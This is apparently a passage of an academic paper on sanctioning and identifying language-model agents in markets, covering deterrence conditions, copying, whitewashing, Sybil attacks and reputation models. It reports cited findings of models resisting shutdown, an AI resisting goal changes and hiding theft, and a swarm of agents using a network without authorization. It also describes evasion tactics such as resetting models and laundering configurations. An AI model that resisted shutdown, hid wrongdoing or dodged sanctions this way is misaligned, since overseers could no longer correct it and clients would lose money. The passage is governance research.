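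Using the gain from a single round can make deterrence look easier than it is. If two firms divide the market for five rounds before the monitor reacts, the penalty has to outweigh five rounds of extra profit. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) simplifies further and requires only that the sanction exceed the gain from deviating. That condition leaves out p, so it is correct only if the institution catches every violation.

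### The five conditions

The inequality can protect a client only if five conditions hold. Detection and attribution determine p, while continuity and stake determine S. The fifth condition, response, is that the comparison between pS and G affects someone's behaviour.

**Detection** means that someone notices the act and recognizes it as a violation. A client will soon notice that $70 is missing, but may never find out that a translation they paid for is bad if they cannot read the language. Nardin and colleagues note that large systems and confidential messages limit what any Detector can observe.

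**Attribution** links the violation to the party meant to bear the sanction. Nardin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to identify who performed an action. The American banks whose customers shared passwords with their agents had this problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that Idowu and colleagues' 2026 survey of ways to prevent collusion among AI agents lists attribution and "identity fluidity" among the open problems.

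**Continuity** means that this party is still present and recognizable to the institution when the sanction takes effect. The fish buyer b7 fails this condition if its operator switches it off before paying and returns as b8.

**Stake** is something of value that the bearer of the sanction can lose, such as money, a good rating or access to future work. The institution must be able to take it away, so a wealthy operator whom the market cannot identify or sue may have very little at stake there.

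**Response** means that the prospect of the loss changes what the decision-maker does. Fornara and Colombetti assume that agents can reason about sanctions, which is reasonable for an operator running a business but can only be settled by experiment for a language model. Researchers disagree about what kind of sanction is likely to work. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues on the general theory, proposes governing agents only through explicit rules with stated penalties, without the informal social pressure that human institutions also use. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* gives informal signals much more weight. It calls an actor sensitive to sanctions if adding a memory of a sanction for a similar act makes the actor less likely to perform that act. A language model could pass this test without owning anything, if its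 operator leaves the memory in the context.

All five conditions have to hold for the same party. For example, if a model diverts money in a way its operator could not have foreseen, a fine on the operator penalizes a party that has something to lose but did not make the decision.

The conditions can also be met partially. A market that catches one thief in five can still deter theft if each thief has enough to lose. But if p or S is zero, increasing the other does not help.

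### Why a $500 fine may cost only $25

The market with $100 jobs shows what happens when continuity and stake are weak. The figures are an illustration and do not come from a real market. With a $6 fee for honest work and $70 from a theft, G is $64. Of every 100 thefts, the market notices 90 and traces 80 to the right account, which it then closes and fines. This makes p equal to 0.8, and the loss must be at least

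S ≥ $64 / 0.8 = $80

A fine of $100 would therefore be sufficient if the operator had to pay it, since the expected loss would be $80. But if the operator has already moved the $70 out of reach and keeps no money with the market, it can either pay the fine or abandon the account and open another. If a new account costs the operator $25 in total, including the registration fee and the work it loses while it has no rating, it will abandon the old one. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × $25 = $20, and theft is still worth $44 more than honest work.

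Raising the fine to $500 or $5,000 would make no difference, because the operator can always choose to lose $25 instead. If F is the announced fine and W is the cost of walking away, the real loss is whichever is smaller, and the deterrence condition becomes

p × min(F, W) ≥ G

Better monitoring would not be enough either. If the market traced every theft, the expected loss would rise only to $25, still far below $64. The market has to raise W to at least $80 or reduce G to $20 or less. Raising W depends on whether the market requires a deposit and how hard it makes whitewashing, which means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Reducing G to $20, with the fee unchanged at $6, means never letting an agent take more than $26 at a time.

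### The sceptical argument

This calculation suggests a general argument against governing language-model agents through norms and sanctions:

1. A threatened sanction deters a party only if detection, attribution, continuity, stake and response all hold for that party.
2. Several of these conditions fail for an agent that its operator can copy, reset, rename and discard at little cost.
3. Therefore, sanctions cannot deter such an agent.
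4. An institution that cannot deter agents cannot govern them.
5. Therefore, institutions with norms and sanctions cannot govern such agents.

The first premise is sound if "hold" means "hold to a sufficient degree". The $25 loss in the example would deter a theft that brings in an extra $15, but not one that brings in an extra $64. A sceptic can therefore claim that sanctions will fail against large temptations, but not that they will always fail. A sanction that works only by informing agents of the norm, rather than by threatening a loss, might not require a stake.

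The second premise is strongest on continuity and stake. An instance owns nothing and may end within minutes, and its operator can abandon the account. Detection is largely unaffected, because people can notice that money is missing without knowing who took it. Attribution often reaches the account but no further. Response remains uncertain until someone tests the model. Much of this also depends on the market's rules. Free registration keeps the stake small, but the market could require identification or a deposit instead. With identification, all five conditions might hold for the operator even though they don't all hold for the agent.

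The fourth premise is the weakest, because deterrence is only one purpose of sanctions. Incapacitation and compensation need fewer conditions, as the table shows.

| Sanction | Detection | Attribution | Continuity | Stake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by threat of loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incapacitation: freezing the current job | Yes | To the account or instance | Only until the freeze | No | No |
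| Incapacitation: lasting ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compensation paid by the violator | Yes | Yes | Until payment | Yes | No |
| Compensation paid from a common fund | Of the loss | No | No | No | No |

A freeze needs the least information about the agent. If the market detects a suspicious transfer and blocks it, the client keeps the money, whether or not the agent fears the freeze or owns anything, and even if the operator opens a new account an hour later. A lasting ban also works without stake or response, but it needs continuity, because the market has to recognize the operator or agent when it comes back.

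Compensation never requires response, because a payment helps the client even if the violator learns nothing from it. If the violator has to pay, the market must identify the violator and collect the money before the violator leaves. Money the market already holds meets both the stake and continuity requirements. If a common fund pays, the market only has to establish that the client suffered a loss.

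A fund protects individual clients but doesn't make theft less attractive. If one job in a hundred ends in a $70 theft, a charge of 70 cents per job covers the losses. If one job in ten does, the charge has to be $7, more than the operator's fee for the work. A freeze reduces completed thefts, but only if the market acts before the money leaves the account.

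## What counts as one agent when agents can be copied

A market can freeze a suspicious transfer without knowing much about who ordered it. To fine or ban an agent, it also needs a rule for what counts as the same agent, so that it can link a theft to an agent and recognize that agent later. Human traders can be identified by their bodies in nearly every case. A language-model agent has no body, but the rule could use any of six things instead: the weights, the instance, the thread (a conversation or job with its history, regardless of which model is answering), the model together with its software, the account, or the operator's whole fleet of agents.

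A penalty applied to a well-chosen unit would fall on the source of the conduct, spare people and firms that had no part in it, and discourage further theft.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | What persists | What someone can duplicate | What a penalty reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers, until the developer changes them | The whole file, exactly | Every copy the developer controls |
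| Instance | Its context, for one job or conversation | Its starting state, any number of times | One run, which may already have ended |
| Thread | The history, even if another model takes over | The history, which can then continue in two directions | The text that later models read |
| Model with its software | The overall arrangement, though each part can change | All of it | Tools and permissions, until the operator restores them |
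| Account | The name, balance and rating | Nothing, but the operator can open more accounts | Money and access that the service controls |
| Fleet | The operator's business | The agents, but not the person or firm behind them | The operator's income, if the market can identify the operator |

Philosophers similarly ask which of these things would be the mind if a language model had one. Beckmann and Butlin note in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the question arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction. The people who run a market are in roughly that position, since they only need a unit whose conduct they can predict and influence.

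Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours treating the conversation thread as the agent. Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons for rejecting the model and the hardware. The model does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. As for the hardware, one chip handles many conversations at once, and a conversation can move between chips.

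Jonathan Birch finds no lasting entity in a conversation. A model produces each token in a separate pass through the weights, and he holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read and uses them to produce each new one. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin think these links make the instance a better candidate for a single agent than the thread. They also take seriously two views that divide models by persona, meaning a stable character such as the helpful assistant.

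*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and the system with its software. It omits the account, presumably because nobody thinks an account could be a self. But accounts matter a great deal in a market because they hold the money.

### One of 100 identical copies steals

Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of one agent in the market with $100 jobs. The copies share weights, harness and instructions. Each takes one job, and copy 37 steals $70.

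Ending copy 37 stops the instance that acted and leaves the other 99 alone, but it costs the operator only a few cents, and replacing it with another copy doesn't reduce future theft. If each copy has a 1% chance of stealing on any job, the 100 copies will still average one theft per round. An employer who dismisses a thief usually ends up with a more honest staff because people differ in honesty, but the new copy is identical to the old one and just as likely to steal.

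This assumes that the tendency to steal comes from something the copies share. But it may come from something only copy 37 read, such as a document containing false payment instructions. In that case, the operator should change the software, for example by requiring approval for any new payee. That addresses the source and harms nobody else, although it would not deter another operator.

The effect of closing the account depends on how the operator registered the copies. If all 100 share one account, closing it also interrupts the 99 honest jobs. If each copy has its own account, closing one costs the operator only $25, the price of a new account in the earlier example. A fine on the operator comes closest to passing all three tests, provided the market can identify the operator and collect. The operator chose to run the copies, keeps their fees and can switch to a model that steals less.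 The other 99 clients still get their work.

The market's rules also help determine who copy 37 is. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates three institutions that treat the same copy differently. One treats it as a new supplier with its own duties and pay, another as a temporary executor that has no account and disappears after the task, and the third as a successor that inherits its source's standing commitment but not its balance. The copy completes the same task in the same way under all three. If copy 37 is a supplier, it owes the $70 itself, and the operator can abandon it. If it is an executor, only its owner can owe the money, which suits a market where copies are easy to make. The simulation shows that software can carry out such rules, but it does not test them against an operator trying to escape a debt.

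### Retraining or withdrawing the model

If the tendency to steal is in the weights, a sanction on the weights can address it in every copy at once. The developer can correct the model by retraining it or incapacitate it by withdrawing it. The market can't do either, but it can press the developer to act or, if it can tell which model an agent uses, refuse agents built on that model.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that none of the usual justifications for punishment works for agents. For example, deleting an instance does not incapacitate the agent, because the same configuration can be running again within seconds, and "one cannot incapacitate a pattern". This holds for deleting instances, but a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop the pattern everywhere by withdrawing them. Hu and colleagues also object that retraining is a technical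 process that people carry out on the model and involves no moral growth, but reducing thefts in a market does not require moral growth.

A more serious objection is that sanctions on a model's weights affect many operators who did nothing wrong. If 10,000 operators use a model and one of them gave it reckless instructions, withdrawing the model also stops the work of the other 9,999. Retraining is less disruptive, but it can change more than the behavior it targets. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code. A correction aimed at theft might also change how a model behaves in jobs where nothing had gone wrong. One theft by one operator's agents is therefore weak grounds for a sanction on weights, though similar thefts across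 many unrelated operators would be much stronger grounds.

Whether the threat of retraining could deter the model itself depends on what the model is trying to preserve. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI system may resist changes to its goals because it could not achieve its present goals after the change. Such a system would have a reason to avoid a theft that led to retraining, but also a reason to hide any theft it did commit.

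Arbel and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. The commitment can reassure a model only if the model's goals belong to its weights. In 2025, Palisade Research told models that a computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more after being told this. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The models may also have been reacting to the wording. One of them, OpenAI's o3, resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down.

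Developers may have some influence over what a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models to identify with their weights, an instance, a model family, a goal or a preference, each with its own rules for what counts as surviving. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Douglas and others in which changing what a model identified with altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. A developer could therefore make a model more or less sensitive to a particular penalty, perhaps without intending to.

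### A thread continues on a newer model

Suppose an agent has taken a translation job and delivered half of it. The operator then switches to a newer model, which reads the history and continues the job.

On Chalmers's view, the client is still dealing with the same agent. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind has taken over, because the newer model cannot use the old one's stored intermediate results and has to compute its own from the transcript. In their example, Claude was asked to follow a line ending in "grab it" and had internally chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began to write the next line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

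A market can accept this argument and still require the rest of the translation. The obligation comes from the deal, so it should stay with the account or the operator, whichever model is answering. Correction does depend on which model acted. If the old model had stolen, retraining the newer one would change weights that had no part in the theft. The transcript might still lead the newer model to continue the old one's plan, so the market would have reason to check the thread as well.

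An operator or developer could also escape a sanction by changing the model. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, imagine a developer whose "Model A" has been sanctioned and who releases "Model A.1", with the parameters shifted by 1%, to reset the model's reputation. They compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original planks remain.

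They use the term identity fluidity for how easily someone can reset, fork (copy and then modify) or fine-tune an agent, and so erase its record. This also weakens leniency programmes, which grant immunity to the first cartel member to confess, because an agent that can avoid punishment by being reset gains little from immunity.

Idowu and colleagues leave open how much an agent must change before it becomes a new one. Counting changed parameters is unlikely to settle the question. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a small add-on can shift a model's internal activity in one fixed direction, which changes its character across many topics. A larger change to the parameters might hardly affect its behavior.

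*Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns robots that keep learning, considers identifying an agent by a hash of its weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A market that relied on the hash would therefore treat an agent as a new one, with no record, after its first update. Relying on names leads to the opposite mistake of treating a changed agent as the same one. Hu and colleagues warn of "config-swap laundering", in which an operator replaces the model, instructions or tools but keeps the name and its good record.

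*Governable Individuals* instead attaches identity to a signed public commitment that limits what the agent is authorized to do. The agent can keep learning, but widening its authority requires a new signature. In the translation job, the obligation would still apply after the operator upgraded the model, as long as the commitment included that obligation and the market could enforce it against someone.

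*This Is So Claude!* describes another test, in which systems of the same kind count as the same if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts. This test is useful to a client choosing a translator. If it were used for sanctions, a model that stopped stealing after retraining would, oddly, become a new agent and no longer owe the old one's debts.

### A memory file moves to a new account

If a market closes an agent's account after a theft, the operator can open another and copy the agent's memory into it without the entry about the theft. The weights, harness, skills and operator are the same, but a penalty on the old account can take only the money left in it.

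The penalty could follow the memory instead. Many philosophers hold that memories, beliefs and character make someone the same person over time. But memory files are easy to sell. If another firm buys the file for its good methods of filling in customs forms, the penalty would fall on a buyer who stole nothing.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes a test of whether agents keep a stable identity. It defines identity as a declared contract that includes the agent's mission, values and lasting commitments, while memory contains experience that the agent can revise. In these terms, the operator has transferred the agent's memory without its commitments. A market could require the commitments to transfer too, as they do for the successors in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*. But it would first have to detect the transfer, and it normally has no access to the operator's files.

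The market's software must also apply the market's announced rule. *Operational Identity* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a system's declared rule for what counts as the same agent matches the rule it follows in practice. For example, a market might say it bans operators while its software compares only account names. The operator with the copied memory would then get back in under a new account name.

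### A swarm causes a harm that nobody chose

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. A householder lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and works with small Qwen agents, an Alexa and a mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorization. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved one of the connections.

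None of the six units works well here. Withdrawing the models would hurt several developers and their other customers for a fault that may not lie in any model's weights. The instances may have ended, and the history is scattered over several threads. Removing one agent's tools might prevent a repeat, but someone would first have to find the agent. Closing the householder's account would punish a person who tapped "Yes" and knew almost nothing about what followed. The agents came from different firms, so there is no single fleet.

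According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every accountability framework from Roman law to the EU's AI Act assumes that at least one identifiable agent was involved enough and knew enough to be responsible. When agents delegate and coordinate, they can collectively behave in ways that nobody designed, and there may be no such responsible agent. The historical claim is too broad, because strict liability makes a party pay for some harms regardless of what it knew. A market could likewise divide the loss among all the firms whose agents took part.

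Dividing the loss compensates the victim but gives each firm only a weak incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose seven firms share a $70 loss equally, and any one of them could have prevented it with a $15 check. The check is worthwhile for the group, but a firm that spent $15 on it would save only $10. Making one firm, such as the one that assembled the swarm, responsible for the whole job would solve this if the market could identify that firm. *Operational Identity* surveys proposals for tamper-evident records of what agents did and how they interacted, which would help identify it.

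### Thin and thick identity

Tracing the unclaimed Claude agent to a person or firm is a problem of thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect this to be difficult even when nobody intends harm, because makers and users of agents risk liability and so have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Researchers have proposed identifiers for individual instances, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether these would work at scale.

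Arbel and colleagues argue that even perfectly tracing AI agents to the people responsible for them would not be enough. The responsible person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. More importantly, even a careful person may be unable to prevent the harm. They ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. Sometimes the company could have chosen or supervised the employee better, but often it could not have known the employee's intentions. The employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. An AI agent also makes many decisions that nobody reviews, and reviewing them all would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. They conclude that the law should also penalize the agent itself, which would change its conduct if the penalties got in the way of its goals.

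To deter, a sanction has to fall on whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna getting the blame for everything either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and the law then has to punish them both.

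If each of the 100 copies cares only about its own job, the penalty should fall on copy 37. If they all want the fleet to earn as much as possible and don't care which copy earns the money, penalizing copy 37 alone is useless. Thick identity requires sorting agents into lasting units that match their goals. This is hard to do from outside because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to sort themselves if they operate through legal entities that own property.

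### Whether duties among humans are enough

Balkin's opposing view, that the law need only divide rights and duties among human beings, is stronger than the Wal-Mart example suggests. An employee can lose wages, savings and freedom, while a language-model agent may have nothing to lose. A developer can also retrain a model and test thousands of copies before release, which no employer can do with an employee.

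Holding people liable for harms their agents cause can reduce those harms even when nobody can predict them individually. If an operator has to repay every theft and its agents steal $70 in one job out of 100, thefts cost it 70 cents per job on average. It would therefore gain by paying up to 70 cents more per job for a model that never steals, which would give developers a reason to build one.

Courts have faced a similar problem with defendants who have dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. Hu and colleagues describe three legal approaches: holding each personality responsible for its own acts, treating the personalities as symptoms rather than agents, and holding the body responsible. Courts have not settled on one. Hu and colleagues think language-model agents are a harder case because they do not share even a body. However, the lack of a shared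 body can be an advantage for sanctions, because prison confines every personality together, whereas fining an operator does not require deciding which persona or instance was guilty.

Balkin's approach is hard to apply when no suitable human is available to hold responsible. Hu and colleagues describe how this could happen in stages. Today's services mostly have identifiable operators. As agents delegate to other agents, the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no responsible person, as with an abandoned agent that is still running. Hu and colleagues would constrain and monitor agents while they act. They do not conclude, as Arbel and colleagues do, that the law should directly punish agents that have no responsible person.

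In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest a remedy from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even if the owner never appears. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. Seizing the funds is the closer parallel because funds, like a ship, are valuable and can't be copied. If the court seized the software, it might hold one copy while another kept running.

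## Reputation when a new name costs almost nothing

Seizing an agent's funds requires a court or some other authority with power over those funds. Many markets have no such authority and rely on reputation instead. They publish a record of how each trader has behaved, and traders use it to decide whom to deal with. A trader who cheats then loses future business without anyone having to impose or collect a fine.

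### How a public record replaces a punisher

Two firms that trade every week can keep each other honest, because either can stop trading if the other cheats. In a large market, two traders may never meet again, so a victim may have no chance to retaliate. With a public record, the cheat's next partner can punish the cheat instead.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models how well reputation works when traders can change their names. In each round, traders are paired at random, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A trader therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. At the end of each round, a fraction α of the traders leaves for good and the same number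 of newcomers arrives, so the average trader stays for 1/α rounds. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they defect against anyone who broke it. A cheat gains 1 at once. In the next round, if the cheat is still in the market, their partner defects instead of cooperating, which lowers the cheat's payoff by 2. If a share α of players leaves each round, cheating brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, meaning that no more than half the players leave each round. Everyone then cooperates, and the average payoff is 1 per round, the highest possible. If players make the wrong move by mistake with a small probability ε, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε.

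### Newcomers who pay their dues

When agents can change names freely, the mild rule no longer deters cheating, because everyone cooperates with newcomers under that rule and a cheat can come back as one.

A much harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever once anybody has defected, works only in theory. A cheat gains nothing from a new name, because the whole market has stopped cooperating. But a single mistyped key or malicious player also ends cooperation for good, and Friedman and Resnick show that the average payoff falls to 0 as soon as mistakes are possible.

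They propose that newcomers "pay their dues" instead. When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is allowed to defect, so the newcomer loses 1 and the veteran gets 2. After that round, the newcomer counts as a veteran. A veteran who breaks the rules has to take a new name and pay dues again.

Veterans collect dues only in some rounds, which a public random signal selects, because collecting more than deterrence requires would be wasteful. To find the right share of rounds, q, consider a veteran who cheats and returns under a new name. The gain is 1. The cheat is still in the market for the next round with probability 1 − α, and dues apply in that round with probability q. If the partner is a veteran, the cheat gets −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2. If the partner is another newcomer, the cheat misses the chance to collect dues and loses 1. In a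 large market with few mistakes, the expected loss is

(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

This equals the gain of 1 when q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of rounds.

Each time a veteran does this, the pair gets 1 in total instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. The average payoff per round falls to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Over a whole stay, a player loses about half a unit out of ten. That loss is small given that it keeps cheats out, but it falls mainly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

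Friedman and Resnick found similar customs online in the 1990s. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. Suspicion can also drive newcomers away. After a supposed 15-year-old deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, the group began checking that members were such parents, which put off some newcomers.

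The paper's main theorem is that no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues when the population is large relative to the error rate. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The proof starts from the fact that veterans must be enough better off than newcomers to deter newcomers from cheating and starting again. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for veterans to exploit newcomers, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. Starting newcomers on small jobs until they have proved themselves is less efficient, because the trade that doesn't take place benefits nobody.

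More forgiving rules don't help much. For example, a market could waive the dues after any round in which nobody appeared to cheat. But with 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, that would happen in only about one round in 23,000.

Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, reached a similar conclusion by studying which strategies survive when the more successful ones spread. A tit-for-tat player cooperates with a new partner, then copies that partner's last move. This strategy does well when names are permanent, but whitewashers can invade unless new names cost enough. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, a whitewasher who defects under a new name each round gets 2 every time, because tit-for-tat players cooperate with each new name. Tit-for-tat players get only 1 from each other, so a new name would have to cost at least 1 to remove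 the whitewasher's advantage. Feldman and Chuang also studied players who treat partners according to their records. These players defeat whitewashers only if they rarely cooperate with strangers, which makes the whole population worse off.

### Entry fees and once-only names

A market could charge an entry fee instead of letting veterans exploit newcomers. If it shares the fees among existing players, the players as a group lose no money, and those who stay for an average length of time get their fee back. Friedman and Resnick point out that players who expect to leave early would still lose money, while others might stay just to collect payments. If the market keeps the money or gives it to charity, these problems disappear, but the fee then excludes people who expect to gain little from taking part.

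In their example, α is 0.1 and money matters to rich players only a hundredth as much as to the others. A rich player gains 1 by cheating and has a 90% chance of needing a new name, so the fee must be at least 111 to deter them. The poorer players would stay away because they can expect a total payoff of at most 10. The same problem arises in a market for agents when some operators handle far more money than others, because a fee high enough to stop theft from large jobs could shut out everyone who does small ones.

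Friedman and Resnick prefer names that each person can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary issues each person one such name per "arena", such as an auction site. People can still use ordinary names there, but others will defect against anyone who does, so everyone has a reason to use the once-only name. The mild rule then works again, with nearly full cooperation and without a fee that would exclude poorer players.

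The intermediary can certify a name without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice types her chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that Alice has not made a request before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. Alice can show the letter to other players as proof that her name is valid. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess the name if Alice used it immediately, so she should wait a random length of time.

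A broader arena makes people more accountable, because a bad record affects them in more places, but it also reveals more about what they do. A single name for the whole internet would link someone's political remarks to their membership of a health forum.

The difficult part is checking that nobody gets two names. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, in practice an authority has to check manually or in person, which can be costly and slow in a large system. For language-model agents, the authority would have to check the operators in this way, since one operator can make as many agents as it likes.

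### Many names at the same time

A whitewasher uses one name after another to escape a bad record. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at once, to cast extra votes, give itself good ratings or fill most of the places in an auction. Dues make it expensive to replace a name after a theft, but they do not reveal that 20 established bidders have the same operator.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* asks whether a computer that knows others only through their messages can tell that two names belong to different parties. Without an authority to vouch for the names, the computer can only set a task that one party could not do alone, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and almost none to check.

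Such puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so a party with ten times that participant's computing power can obtain ten names. If a small firm's laptop has to be able to pass the test, a data centre can pass it thousands of times. Douceur also shows that everyone has to take the test at the same time, since otherwise one computer can solve puzzles one after another and obtain a new name each time, without limit. A market that admits newcomers whenever they arrive cannot test them all at once, so these puzzles do little against whitewashing either, beyond making each new name take some computing time.

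Letting established members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If three members can admit a newcomer, anyone who gets three names accepted can use them to admit any number of additional names. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

A market might instead calculate reputations in a way that false names cannot exploit. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric measure can do this. A measure is symmetric if a trader's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them. An attacker can copy the entire pattern with false names, and the false name in the best trader's position in the copy then gets the best trader's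 score.

They also proved that some asymmetric measures resist false names. These measures start from somebody the client already trusts, often the client itself. Maximum flow, for example, treats ratings as pipes and calculates how much trust can flow from the client to a trader. Trust can reach an attacker's false names only through ratings that real traders gave the attacker, so no false name can score higher than the attacker earned honestly.

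Stannat and colleagues point out that this limits each name's score but not the total. Suppose an attacker who has earned a score of 5 creates 100 false names and rates them all highly. Each name can then also have a score of 5. If clients hire anyone with that score, the attacker could steal from 100 clients using a record that justified trusting it with one job.

Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total benefit of an attack with the honest work that the attacker put in. Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued in 2011 that any measure with three reasonable properties allows attackers to gain an unlimited amount relative to their work. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof did not properly count the attacker's contribution, and that the result fails once this is corrected. They give a set of requirements that rule out unlimited gains, though some useless measures also meet them.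 *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) likewise aims to limit what attackers can gain from false names rather than prevent such attacks.

### Why a better reputation can increase temptation

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that reputation can become a weaker deterrent to cheating as it grows. An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal because clients entrust it with more money.

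In their model, reputation consists of a level and a maturity, each between 0 and 1. The level measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent in each period. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a perfect level of 1 but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a volume of 0.2, a fifth of what it would get with a long record.

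In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals once. Honest work earns a fee f on each dollar entrusted, and the agent also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If the agent steals, it gets a share θ of the money, then pays a re-entry cost and continues with a worse reputation or a new name. The discount factor β is the value today of a dollar received next period. It is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, because the next fee comes sooner.

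Gatta and colleagues apply the model to markets with free registration, such as those that could use ERC-8004, a proposed public registry of agents and their ratings. The "agent" can be the software itself or an operator who decides when the software should steal, because the model only requires a decision-maker who compares profits.

The comparison becomes simple if reputations change extremely slowly. In the limit, an honest agent keeps the same volume v forever, and an agent that restarts stays at a low volume v₀. Spending on quality would achieve nothing, so the agent spends nothing on it. Honest work is then worth

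f v / (1 − β)

which is the value today of receiving the fee in every period. An agent that steals once and then works honestly under a new name gets

θ v − k + β f v₀ / (1 − β)

where k is the re-entry cost. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the temptation to steal:

[θ − f / (1 − β)] v − k + β f v₀ / (1 − β)

Only the first term depends on the agent's current volume. If θ(1 − β) − f is positive, the bracket is positive too, and the temptation to steal grows as clients entrust more money to the agent. If θ(1 − β) − f is negative, a better reputation makes theft less attractive.

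### The same theft with more or less patience

The baseline figures of Gatta and colleagues match the market with $100 jobs, with θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06. The re-entry cost is 0.05 and the restart volume is 0.01. If a volume of 1 stands for $100 per period, re-entry costs $5 and a new name attracts $1 of business per period. The table compares the two choices for agents with different reputations. (An agent could also steal again under each new name, but 70 cents would not cover the $5.)

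| Money entrusted per period | Honest work, β = 0.90 | One theft and restart, β = 0.90 | Honest work, β = 0.95 | One theft and restart, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.00 | $2.54 | $12.00 | $3.14 |
| $30 | $18.00 | $16.54 | $36.00 | $17.14 |
| $60 | $36.00 | $37.54 | $72.00 | $38.14 |
| $100 | $60.00 | $65.54 | $120.00 | $66.14 |

At β = 0.90, theft pays once v exceeds about 0.45, or $45 per period, so the market is at risk only from its most reputable agents. At β = 0.95, theft never pays, and the advantage of honesty grows with reputation.

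This is because each additional dollar entrusted to the agent lets it steal 70 cents instead of earning a 6-cent fee, an immediate gain of 64 cents. After a theft, it would also lose the later fees on that dollar. Those fees are worth 54 cents today at β = 0.90, which is less than the gain, and $1.14 at β = 0.95, which is more.

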